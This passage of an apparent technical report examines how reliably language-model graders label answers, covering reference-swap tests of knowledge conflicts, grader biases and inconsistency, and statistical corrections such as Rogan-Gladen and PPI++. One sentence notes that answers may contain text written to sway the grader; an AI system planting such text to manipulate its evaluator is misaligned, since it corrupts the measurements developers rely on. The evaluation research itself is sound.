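| GPT-4 with explanations, no rubric | 15.6 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 with explanations and rubric | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
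| One score per label, averaged from GPT-4's scores with the rubric | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |

Without the rubric, using the explanations made the scoring worse. With it, using each answer's explanation was barely better than giving every answer with the same label the same average score. Most of the benefit seems to have come from learning what the labels meant to the workers. "Missing minor", for example, corresponded to about 79 points on average, not 70. The individual explanations helped to rank answers with the same label, but only moderately for minor omissions and hardly at all for major ones, on which the experts also agreed poorly with each other.

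GPT-4 also didn't rescore "complete" or "missing all" ratings, which made up 85% of the completeness labels, because their explanations rarely contained anything to base a finer score on. Rescaling didn't change overall agreement between the workers either. Wadhwa and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the method keeps real differences of opinion, but it also means that rescaling won't raise a low alpha.

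For the television labels, a score could separate an answer that omits a minor feature from one that omits the menu path, though both are "partial". It couldn't settle a disagreement between "partial" and "hallucinated", because these are different faults, not points on a scale. Explanations would still help there, by showing whether one annotator had missed the invented detail and needs to be more careful, or had seen it and thought the manual supported it, in which case the definition needs to be clearer.

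## Whether the grader keeps to the passage

A language model, like a human annotator, can decide that an answer is hallucinated by checking the manual or by relying on memory. Models learn many facts in training, including facts about televisions. Under the six-label prompt, the grader should set those facts aside even when the manual contradicts them. A contradiction between the supplied text and what the grader learned in training is called a knowledge conflict.

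Conflicts can easily arise in ordinary use. A manual may contain a misprint, or the manufacturer may have moved a setting to another menu after the grader's training ended. Reference answers can be wrong too. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 that GPT-4 had written for the popular MT-Bench benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

### Swapping the reference answer

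In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones to see whether graders would follow the change. One question was who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original reference is Gianluigi Buffon, and the replacement is Joyce John II, who was not a footballer. GPT-4o wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference, which gives four pairings of answer and reference.

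| Reference | Answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon (original) | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon (original) | Joyce John II | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II (swapped) | Joyce John II | Correct |
| Joyce John II (swapped) | Buffon | Incorrect |

The graders used SimpleQA's prompt, under which the reference alone decides the grade. A grader that follows it should therefore do equally well with either reference. Lee and colleagues measure the difference as

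$$\text{gap}=\text{ACC}^{o}-\text{ACC}^{s}$$

where $\text{ACC}^{o}$ is the share of right verdicts on the two pairings with the original reference, and $\text{ACC}^{s}$ is the share on the two with the swapped one.

They tested 13 graders on 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, SciQ (school science) and PopQA (facts about people and things), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. In a random swap, the wrong reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake a person might make, such as naming Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The table gives the gap in percentage points for seven of the graders.

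| Grader | Natural Questions, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
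| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A grader that rejected every answer would have scored 50%. The next table shows how five graders treated the two answers when the SciQ reference was a random wrong one.

| Grader | Accepted the answer that matched the reference | Failed to reject the originally correct answer |
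|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to graders relying too much on what they learned in training. That seems right, but the graders did so in different ways. A grader that ignored the reference and marked answers only from memory would accept Buffon, reject Joyce John II and score 0%. GPT-4o mostly rejected both answers, as if an answer had to match the reference and also be true. The small reasoning version of Qwen-3 mostly accepted both, as if an answer only had to meet one of those conditions.

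If the television manual contained an error, a grader like GPT-4o might apply the label "hallucinated" to an answer that repeated it, while one like the small Qwen-3 might pass an answer that contradicted the manual but was true.

Further tests support the explanation that training is the cause. When the swapped reference was the grader's own wrong answer to the question, the gap on Natural Questions almost disappeared, so the graders could evidently follow an incorrect reference when it matched their own answer. Gaps were larger when the swapped name was very well known, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was obscure. They were small for facts that change quickly and larger for facts that never change.

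This is mildly reassuring for grading against a product manual. A model probably has only a weak memory of the menu path on one particular television, so it should follow the manual more readily than it would a passage on school science. Its memory seems more likely to conflict with the manual on general facts about televisions, or on a setting that most sets keep in the same place.

### Whether a larger grader helps

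Lee and colleagues conclude that making the grader larger does not solve the problem. Their results support this for models that don't reason before they reply. The SciQ gap grew from 44.3 to 49.3 points between the two sizes of Qwen-3, and from 42.3 to 57.6 between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen-2.5. It shrank for Llama 3.1, from 48.0 to 41.1.

The reasoning models don't fit the conclusion. Going from 4 billion to 30 billion parameters cut the gap on SciQ from 40.0 points to 13.8, and by roughly half or more on the other three datasets. Size seems to have helped once the model could reason, though this is only one pair of models. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, never had a gap above 2.8 points on any dataset. OpenAI hasn't published its size, so this result doesn't settle whether scale helps, but it does show that the failure is avoidable. The paper's statement that all the graders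 had substantial drops is therefore too strong.

### What instructions can do

Random swaps can produce absurd references, which a grader might reasonably treat as data errors, and SimpleQA's prompt doesn't cover that case. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a firmer prompt with GPT-4o, saying that the reference might differ from the grader's own knowledge and that the grader should use only the reference. They also tried worked examples with swapped references, and step-by-step reasoning with and without a majority vote over several replies. The table again gives the gap in percentage points.

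| Prompt for GPT-4o | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Firmer instructions | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step by step | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Step by step, majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Firmer instructions helped on every dataset, so part of the problem was that the standard prompt didn't make clear whether the grader had to keep to the passage. But a gap of 34.1 points remained on SciQ, even though the firmer instructions were about as clear as they could be.

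Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps but raised it to 66.2 points for random swaps on SciQ. A gap that large means accuracy on swapped references was at most 34%, well below the 50% a grader would get by rejecting every answer, so GPT-4o must often have graded from memory alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning increases reliance on memory when the conflict is severe. On PopQA, however, reasoning reduced the gap even for random swaps.

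Lee and colleagues also read the reasoning in 50 cases where GPT-4o had graded correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it. In every case, the reasoning showed GPT-4o explicitly overriding the reference. For example, one swapped reference gave Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* as Bing Russell, and the answer agreed. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the right answer was Shere Khan, then marked the answer incorrect. These cases show how the override happens but not how often, because the researchers chose only cases where reasoning had led to a wrong grade.

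The override also makes such failures easy to find. A program could search the explanations for remarks that the reference is wrong and send those cases to a person, though it would miss cases where the grader labels an answer "good" without an explanation.

### Whole passages and newer models

All of these references were short answers, and swapped references are rare in practice. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked how Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 30 answers against normal references. The grader's only mistake was to override the reference for the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" It accepted an answer that fitted a different reading of the question from the one the reference was based on.

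The best evidence about whole passages comes from models that answer questions, not models that grade answers. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested six models with passages that agreed with what the model had learned in training, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One set of passages was about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. For a model that attributes the grooves to a boulder, the plausible contradiction is that the pull of Mars's gravity made them, and the absurd one is that a dance party did.

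The models had to choose an answer using only the passage, and all of them did worse when the passage contradicted what they had learned. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. So GPT-5's near-perfect results with swapped references may not carry over to whole passages, even for a later model from the same company.

Sun, Bai and Dredze also found that a conflict made little difference when the model only had to copy out the relevant sentence. Having models repeat the supplied text made them rely on it more, so a grader might keep closer to the manual if it had to quote the relevant lines before choosing a label. They didn't test this on grading, but they found that a model-based grader from one of their source datasets was prone to knowledge conflicts, and they switched to multiple-choice questions to avoid the problem.

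Fact-checking is closer to grading because the model reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the claim holds. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models several times each for a verdict without evidence, and called a model confident if its verdict never changed. They then supplied evidence that GPT-4o had altered to be false. Models that had been confident and right kept their verdict in between 30% (Llama 3 8B) and 72% (DeepSeek-V3) of cases.

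Sun, Shang and colleagues count this persistence as a strength, since a fact-checker should resist false evidence. A grader that checks support should instead judge by the passage, even when the passage is false. Larger models in a family did better in their tests, but their measure also counts resistance as success, so the result does not show that larger models keep closer to a passage.

In their results, accurate evidence changed a model's verdict in only 25% to 44% of cases where the model had been confident and wrong, which is worrying for either purpose.

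*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a 2026 grader, GPT-5.4, on real passages but planted no conflicts. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a student policy chatbot from 0 to 2, and GPT-5.4 saw the same retrieved text as the chatbot.

| | Human average | GPT-5.4 average | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 1.632 | 1.667 | 0.400 |
| Correctness | 1.240 | 1.442 | 0.144 |

GPT-5.4 did better on support than on correctness, but agreement on individual answers was modest even for support. Without planted conflicts, we can't tell whether memory caused any of the disagreement. Nobody seems to have tried a swapped manual page on a current grader, so we don't know how large the problem is for the television task.

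### When the grader doesn't know the answer

A grader depends almost completely on the reference when it doesn't know the answer, and may ignore the reference when it does. Krumdick and colleagues showed this by having each grader answer the finance, mathematics and reasoning questions before grading other models' answers. The table gives each grader's kappa with the experts when it marked single answers correct or incorrect.

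| Grader | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every grader was close to chance on the questions it couldn't answer. A human-written reference brought all five up to at least 0.56. It also let a weaker grader, Qwen 2.5 7B, grade better than GPT-4o did without one.

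The correctness of the reference mattered most. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average kappa across the five graders was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after people had verified them. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain a mistake. References taken from unrelated questions gave 0.50, so the graders evidently disregarded them.

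With the edited references, unlike the swapped ones, the graders mostly followed the mistake and marked correct answers wrong. The kind of mistake probably explains the difference. A subtle slip in a long financial calculation is hard to spot, while almost any model can detect that Bing Russell isn't in *The Jungle Book*. Krumdick and colleagues did find some cases, though, where a grader caught the mistake and overruled the reference.

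A grader that overrules the reference only when it is sure the reference is wrong might be ideal for judging factual correctness. But a company that wants answers to match its manual would rather have the grader follow the manual and report any suspected mistake separately.

### The same answers under two definitions

The prompt must also make clear whether the grader should use its own knowledge. Valjakka and colleagues tested this with 300 general-knowledge questions, each answered by three small models. Seven graders labelled the 900 answers under two main prompts. One was for checking whether the passage supported each answer, and it ruled out outside knowledge. The other was for checking factual correctness, and it stated that true additions were not hallucinations.

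A person had checked the answers for factual correctness and labelled 499 correct and 401 incorrect. The table counts how often each grader disagreed with those labels.

| Grader | Support prompt: sound answers failed | Support prompt: faulty answers passed | Correctness prompt: sound answers failed | Correctness prompt: faulty answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
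| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 48 | 95 | 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 61 | 51 | 136 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

Changing the prompt had a large effect on GPT-5.4, which had failed 76% of the sound answers under the support prompt, but little effect on Claude Opus 4.7, which had failed 17%.

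The labels record factual correctness, so this table doesn't show that Claude was the better grader of support. It counts a grader as wrong for following the support prompt and failing an answer that added something true but absent from the passage. GPT-5.4 may have followed the instructions more literally, while Claude may have used outside knowledge despite them or read "supported" more generously. Valjakka and colleagues don't identify the cause. Human labels for support on the same answers would show which model better suits a company with a manual.

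Two further experiments suggest that true additions caused most of the disagreement. Removing the extra material from a sample of answers cut the share of sound answers that GPT-5-mini failed from 52.9% to 23.2%. Valjakka and colleagues also wrote a short and a structured version of each definition, to check whether the longer correctness prompt had helped only because it was more detailed. The definition affected agreement far more than the amount of detail did. GPT-5-mini's kappa was 0.41 and 0.31 with the two support prompts, and 0.71 and 0.74 with the two correctness prompts.

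The correctness prompt worked less well with the small graders. With it, Llama-3-8B passed 260 faulty answers, up from 108. The prompt's definition depends on the grader's own knowledge, and Llama-3-8B may have had too little knowledge to detect false details.

If an error is defined as a statement the source doesn't support, the grader needs the complete source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a grader checking text against a reference answer instead of the source article scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it scored with neither. It marked true sentences as unsupported because the reference answer left them out, although the article included them.

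### What "hallucinated" has to mean

The television prompt defines a hallucination as information that did not come from the manual. This implies that true additions count, such as the earlier example that the television draws a little power in standby, but the definition doesn't make this explicit. Other recent definitions are more explicit, and they conflict.

- The prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) would make this hallucinated, because it expressly includes facts that are true only by outside knowledge.
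- The prompt in *WinSyn* (2026) counts common knowledge as supported, so the addition would pass if the grader thought it was common knowledge.
- *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) has a separate label for sentences that only outside knowledge supports, and keeps "fabricated" for those that nothing supports.
- *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) asks of each claim where it came from and whether it is true. The addition would be "recall", meaning correct outside knowledge, and a false one would be a hallucination.

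The exception for common knowledge is risky in customer service because it encourages the grader to rely on its memory again, and two graders may disagree about what counts as common knowledge. A safer exception would cover only what a reader needs to understand the text, such as the meanings of words. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* treats knowledge of language this way, as background to every document.

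Separating true additions from false ones would help a developer understand why a system goes beyond the manual. But the grader would have to identify which additions are true, and Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that it will often be wrong about unfamiliar subjects. The distinction doesn't matter for a rewriter, which should remove both kinds.

For the television task, then, the definition should cover true additions and disagreements with the manual. It might read:

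> Hallucination: the answer contains information that the manual section neither states nor directly implies, even if the information is true. If you think the manual section is wrong, grade by the manual section anyway and mention the problem separately.

GPT-4o's results with firmer instructions show that a grader may not keep to the passage even when told to. A developer can test for this by changing one detail in each of 50 manual sections, such as the number of hours before the television switches itself off, then writing one answer that matches the original section and one that matches the changed version. Grading both answers against both versions gives the same four pairings that Lee and colleagues used, but with a whole passage instead of a short reference.

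## How grading errors distort results, and how to correct for them

A language model that grades from what it learned in training instead of from the reference passage will fail some correct answers and pass some incorrect ones. For a developer choosing between two answering systems, the number of these errors matters less than whether the grader makes them equally often for both.

### When a flawed grader can still rank systems

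Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, compare a consistently biased grader to a strict teacher who gives everyone low marks but still puts the class in the right order. They used 11 language models and two string-matching rules to grade nine systems' answers to 400 trivia questions. One rule checked only whether the answer contained the reference answer. On individual answers, its chance-corrected agreement with people was a modest 0.64, but its ranking of the nine systems correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking.

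The scores were much less reliable than the rankings. A grader could agree with people on more than 90% of answers and still give a system a score more than 10 points off. The nine systems ranged from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, which probably made them easier to rank than two versions of one product.

The strict-teacher argument can be made exact. Let $t$ be the true share of faulty answers. Sensitivity $s$ is the share of faulty answers that the grader flags (called recall earlier), and specificity $c$ is the share of sound answers that it passes. The grader then flags a share

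$$o = t\,s + (1-t)(1-c)$$

of all answers. If $s$ and $c$ are the same for two systems, the gap between their observed rates is $s+c-1$ times the true gap. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, a true gap of 2 points shrinks to 1.6, but the better system still comes out ahead if there are enough answers.

The order can reverse if the error rates differ between systems, as in this made-up example:

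| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are hallucinated | 8% | 6% |
| Hallucinated answers flagged | 85% | 85% |
| Other answers wrongly flagged | 3% | 10% |
| Answers the grader reports as hallucinated | 9.6% | 14.5% |

For system B, the measured hallucination rate is 0.06 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.10 = 0.145. This is about 50% higher than system A's measured rate, even though system B hallucinates less often.

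A smaller difference in false alarms could also make B look worse than A. Sound answers far outnumber hallucinated ones, so any false-alarm rate above about 4.7% for B would be enough. To measure the difference between rates of 3% and 4.7% to within 1.7 points, people would have to label about 1,000 sound answers from each system.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that grading errors reversed the ranking of two models. Two graders marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the graders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points below Qwen.

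Other reversals are milder. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, ranked six chatbots by how often a grader preferred their replies, using 100 random splits of the data. As a grader, Gemini 3 Flash never reproduced the full human ranking, but its average Kendall's tau was 0.867, the value that a single swapped pair would give. GPT-4.1 reproduced the full ranking in 86% of splits.

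Raw labels are therefore probably good enough to tell a strong system from a weak one, but a developer shouldn't trust them for a gap of a few points without checking the grader's error rates on each system.

### Biases that can affect systems unequally

Leniency is the best documented bias. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty school programs. Most graders accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected the largest share of valid feedback, 16.2%.

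Graders can be especially lenient about incomplete work, which matters for the label "partial". *OSReward* (2026) tests graders on tasks that an AI agent carries out on a computer. Two-thirds of all grading errors were accepting an unfinished task, and this was the most common error for every grader. A few models, including GPT-5.2, were strict overall, so a developer can't assume that a grader is lenient without testing it.

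Lenient grading favours the system that makes more of the errors the grader misses. If a grader fails to flag most partial answers, a system that often leaves out steps will look better than one that includes them but sometimes invents a detail.

Length and format can sway graders too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added a fixed string of harmless padding to responses and had graders pick the better of two. Their measure of bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. These figures come from comparisons between responses, so the effect on a single label could be smaller.

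*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates biases like these from ordinary errors. A grader makes an ordinary error when it misses a false statement because it doesn't know the subject. It is biased if its verdict changes when someone adds bold type, a citation or a confident tone without changing the quality of the answer. The paper's benchmark covers 12 such biases. The distinction is useful here because systems differ in style, and a grader that favours lists will favour whichever system writes more of them. A system's answers may also contain text written to sway the grader.

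The order of the labels in the prompt can also matter. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models grade texts on a five-point scale and rotated the list of scores, so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased grader would choose each position 20% of the time. These are the results for news summaries:

| Grader | Chose the first option | Chose the last option |
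|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The order of the scores affects different models in different directions, so no single order is safe for every grader. When a grader scored several responses to the same prompt, changing that order changed which response ranked highest on 15% to 41% of prompts.

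The six-label prompt lists "good" first, so a grader like GPT-OSS-20B might pass too many answers. Nobody seems to have tested this with error labels, which differ more from each other than neighbouring scores do. In any case, the remedy of averaging over a few random label orders takes little compute. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that three random orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave, for the models that improved at all.

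Separate yes-or-no questions may not avoid the problem. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria changed the scores.

### Different labels on different runs

A grader can also give the same answer different labels on different runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the grader's own majority verdict. The median was only 4% to 6%, so a few hard pairs caused most of the inconsistency. Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so these rates are probably higher than a typical developer would see.

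The rate also depends on what is being graded. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that graders' ratings of summaries were least consistent for fluency, which suggests that the label "disfluent" may also be applied inconsistently. On a set of general chatbot questions, Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three models tested, gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

Random inconsistency does less harm to a comparison than consistent bias. It lowers sensitivity and specificity, which shrinks the measured gap between two systems, but it doesn't favour either one unless it affects their answers unequally. The random variation also largely averages out over many answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses, had GPT-4o mini score 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but this was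 about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models, so *MÖVE* advises reading its ranking as broad tiers.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports separately how often three runs give the same score and how well the scores match human scores, because a consistent grader can still be wrong.

### Correcting a rate

If a developer knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the true rate follows from the observed one. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Multiplying out the earlier equation gives

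$$o = t\,(s+c-1) + (1-c)$$

and solving for $t$ gives

$$t=\frac{o+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

Suppose the grader flags 12% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is then (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80 = 8.75%. The flagged rate is higher because the grader wrongly flagged about 4.6% of all answers and missed errors in only 1.3%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues use the same formula to estimate the share of correct answers. They treat sound answers as the positive class, so what they call sensitivity is called specificity here, and vice versa. Mixing up the two conventions would give a wrong result with no obvious sign of the error.

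The denominator, $s+c-1$, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags sound and faulty answers equally often. Dividing by a low J makes the correction unstable. In the FACTS Grounding tests, GPT-4o with the whole-answer prompt caught 6% of faulty answers and wrongly failed 1% of sound ones, so its J was 0.05. A one-point error in the observed rate would become a 20-point error in the corrected rate.

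The correction can also make a comparison worse. Suppose a developer measures the false-alarm rate on a mixture of answers from systems A and B and applies the average, about 6.5%, to both. The corrected rates are 3.9% for A and 10.2% for B. The order is still wrong, and the gap has grown from 4.9 points to 6.3. To recover the true rates, 8% for A and 6% for B, the developer has to measure the grader's error rates separately for each system.

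Fiedler's biology results show both this problem and the downside of avoiding it. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the last row.

| Method | Grader: Mistral Large | Grader: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both systems | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

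Sharing the error rates moved the estimates further from the true lead, more than doubling the distance with Mistral Large and increasing it by about 60% with Gemma 4 31B. Using separate rates avoided a confident wrong answer, but the intervals were too wide to be useful because J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09 with one grader and 0.18 with the other.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues are more optimistic about reusing error rates. Their simulations show that the formula stays accurate when the share of faulty answers changes, as long as the grader's error rates on sound and faulty answers stay the same. That is a reasonable assumption for a new batch of answers from the same system, but Fiedler's results show that it can fail for a different system, so a developer should measure the error rates again before comparing systems.

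### Correcting six labels

With six labels, a table of error rates replaces sensitivity and specificity. Let $M_{ab}$ be the share of answers with human label $b$ to which the grader gives label $a$. This table is called a confusion matrix. If $\mathbf{t}$ lists the true shares of the six labels and $\mathbf{o}$ the observed shares, then

$$\mathbf{o}=M\,\mathbf{t}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathbf{t}=M^{-1}\mathbf{o}$$

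provided that $M$ has an inverse. Each column of $M$ adds up to 1, so a developer has to estimate 30 separate rates instead of two.

Rare labels make this correction unreliable. In the television study, 12 of 700 answers were disfluent, so a random sample of 200 would contain about three. Suppose that 2% of answers are really disfluent, and that the grader correctly labels two-thirds of them and mislabels 1% of the others as disfluent. It would then label 2.3% of answers disfluent. If it correctly labels all three disfluent answers in the sample, the correction gives 1.3%, but if it correctly labels only one, the correction gives 4.1%. The matrix inverse depends on every column, so a bad estimate for "disfluent" also distorts the corrected shares of other labels.

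Lee, Zeng and colleagues tried the six-label correction in a simulation with 1,000 conference papers and six possible recommendations, using 200 papers to estimate the matrix. The table gives the average number of papers over ten repetitions for three of the recommendations.

| | Reject | Weak reject | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 150 | 300 | 200 |
| Raw labels | 127 | 322 | 157 |
| Corrected | 150 | 280 | 195 |

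The correction removed nearly all of the error for two recommendations but hardly any for "weak reject". It also made the estimates more variable. The published standard errors imply that a single corrected estimate for "weak reject" typically varied by about 37 papers, compared with 11 for a raw estimate. A developer runs the evaluation once, not ten times, so the raw count for that label could easily be closer to the truth.

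They suggest merging rare labels before correcting. For a pass rate, a developer can merge every label except "good" and return to the formula with two error rates. But after merging, those rates can also differ between systems because the systems produce different mixes of faulty answers. Suppose a grader catches 90% of hallucinated answers and 40% of partial ones. If 80% of one system's faulty answers are hallucinated and the rest are partial, the grader catches 80% of that system's faulty answers. If the proportions are reversed, it catches only 50%.

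### Margins of error and human labels

A corrected rate is uncertain because both the observed rate and the error rates come from samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues combine these uncertainties in an approximate formula, given here with faulty answers as the positive class:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat t)\approx\frac{\dfrac{o(1-o)}{n}+(1-t)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_{\text{sound}}}+t^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_{\text{faulty}}}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

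Here $n$ is the number of answers that only the grader has labelled, and $m_{\text{sound}}$ and $m_{\text{faulty}}$ are the numbers of sound and faulty answers that people have also labelled. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, apart from some small-sample adjustments.

In the 12% example, suppose the grader labels 1,000 answers and people label 200 others chosen at random. The margin of error is about ±4.8 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 13.5%. More than half of the uncertainty, before dividing by J², comes from the estimate of specificity, so having the grader label more answers would help only a little.

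The 200 human labels alone would give a smaller margin, ±3.9 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that a corrected grader with equal sensitivity and specificity can do better than its human labels alone only if both exceed about 85%. That threshold is for the most favourable case, in which half of the answers are faulty. None of the seven graders they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier test.

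Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It starts with the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them. A version called PPI++ estimates the true rate as

$$\hat t = h_m+\lambda\,(o_n-o_m)$$

where $h_m$ is the share of the human-labelled answers that people found faulty, $o_m$ is the share of those answers that the grader flagged, and $o_n$ is the share it flagged among the rest. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the grader's labels follow the human ones.

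Suppose that people find faults in 9% of the 200 answers they check, and that the grader flags 12.5% of those answers and 12% of the other 1,000. The 200 answers seem to have slightly more faults than the rest, so the estimate should be a little below 9%. With a grader of this quality, $\lambda$ is about 0.5, and the estimate is 9% + 0.5 × (12% − 12.5%) = 8.75%.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
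|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±4.8 points |
| Human labels alone | ±3.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.0 points |

Without a grader, people would have to label about 335 answers instead of 200 to match PPI++. If the grader is useless, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. A developer can also apply the formula to each of the six labels separately, without inverting a matrix, although the estimates for rare labels will still be rough.

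Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, even the basic form of prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction formula unless the grader is perfect. They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with human labels for a random 10% of each set. Their 90% intervals for one chatbot's win rate over another were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the correction formula. In some cases, intervals from the raw grader labels never contained the true value.

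PPI++ was clearly the better of the two corrections, but it probably gained nothing from the graders in this test. Each set had only 41 to 49 human labels. By the usual approximation, those labels alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The graders were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

PPI++ needs a random sample of human-labeled answers from every system being compared. In Fiedler's biology test, it put Gemma ahead with both graders, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. It is the best of these methods when a developer can collect new labels for each system, but it can't fully make up for a grader that hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

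### Panels of graders

A developer could instead give each answer to several graders and take a majority vote. This works well if the graders' mistakes are independent. In that case, if each grader is right 80% of the time, a majority of five would be right about 94% of the time.

Graders tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues sampled several votes from the same model and found that the correlation between errors was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models. Under their statistical model, with a correlation of 0.7, five votes would raise an accuracy of 80% only to about 81%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. Feng, Zhang and Chen similarly found that averaging repeated runs leaves the systematic part of the error unchanged.

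A majority vote is particularly poor at correcting leniency, because most of the panel will pass the same faulty answer. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a veto, in which a few votes are enough to reject an answer. The table gives the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback across the six systems that people had checked.

| Method | Largest error |
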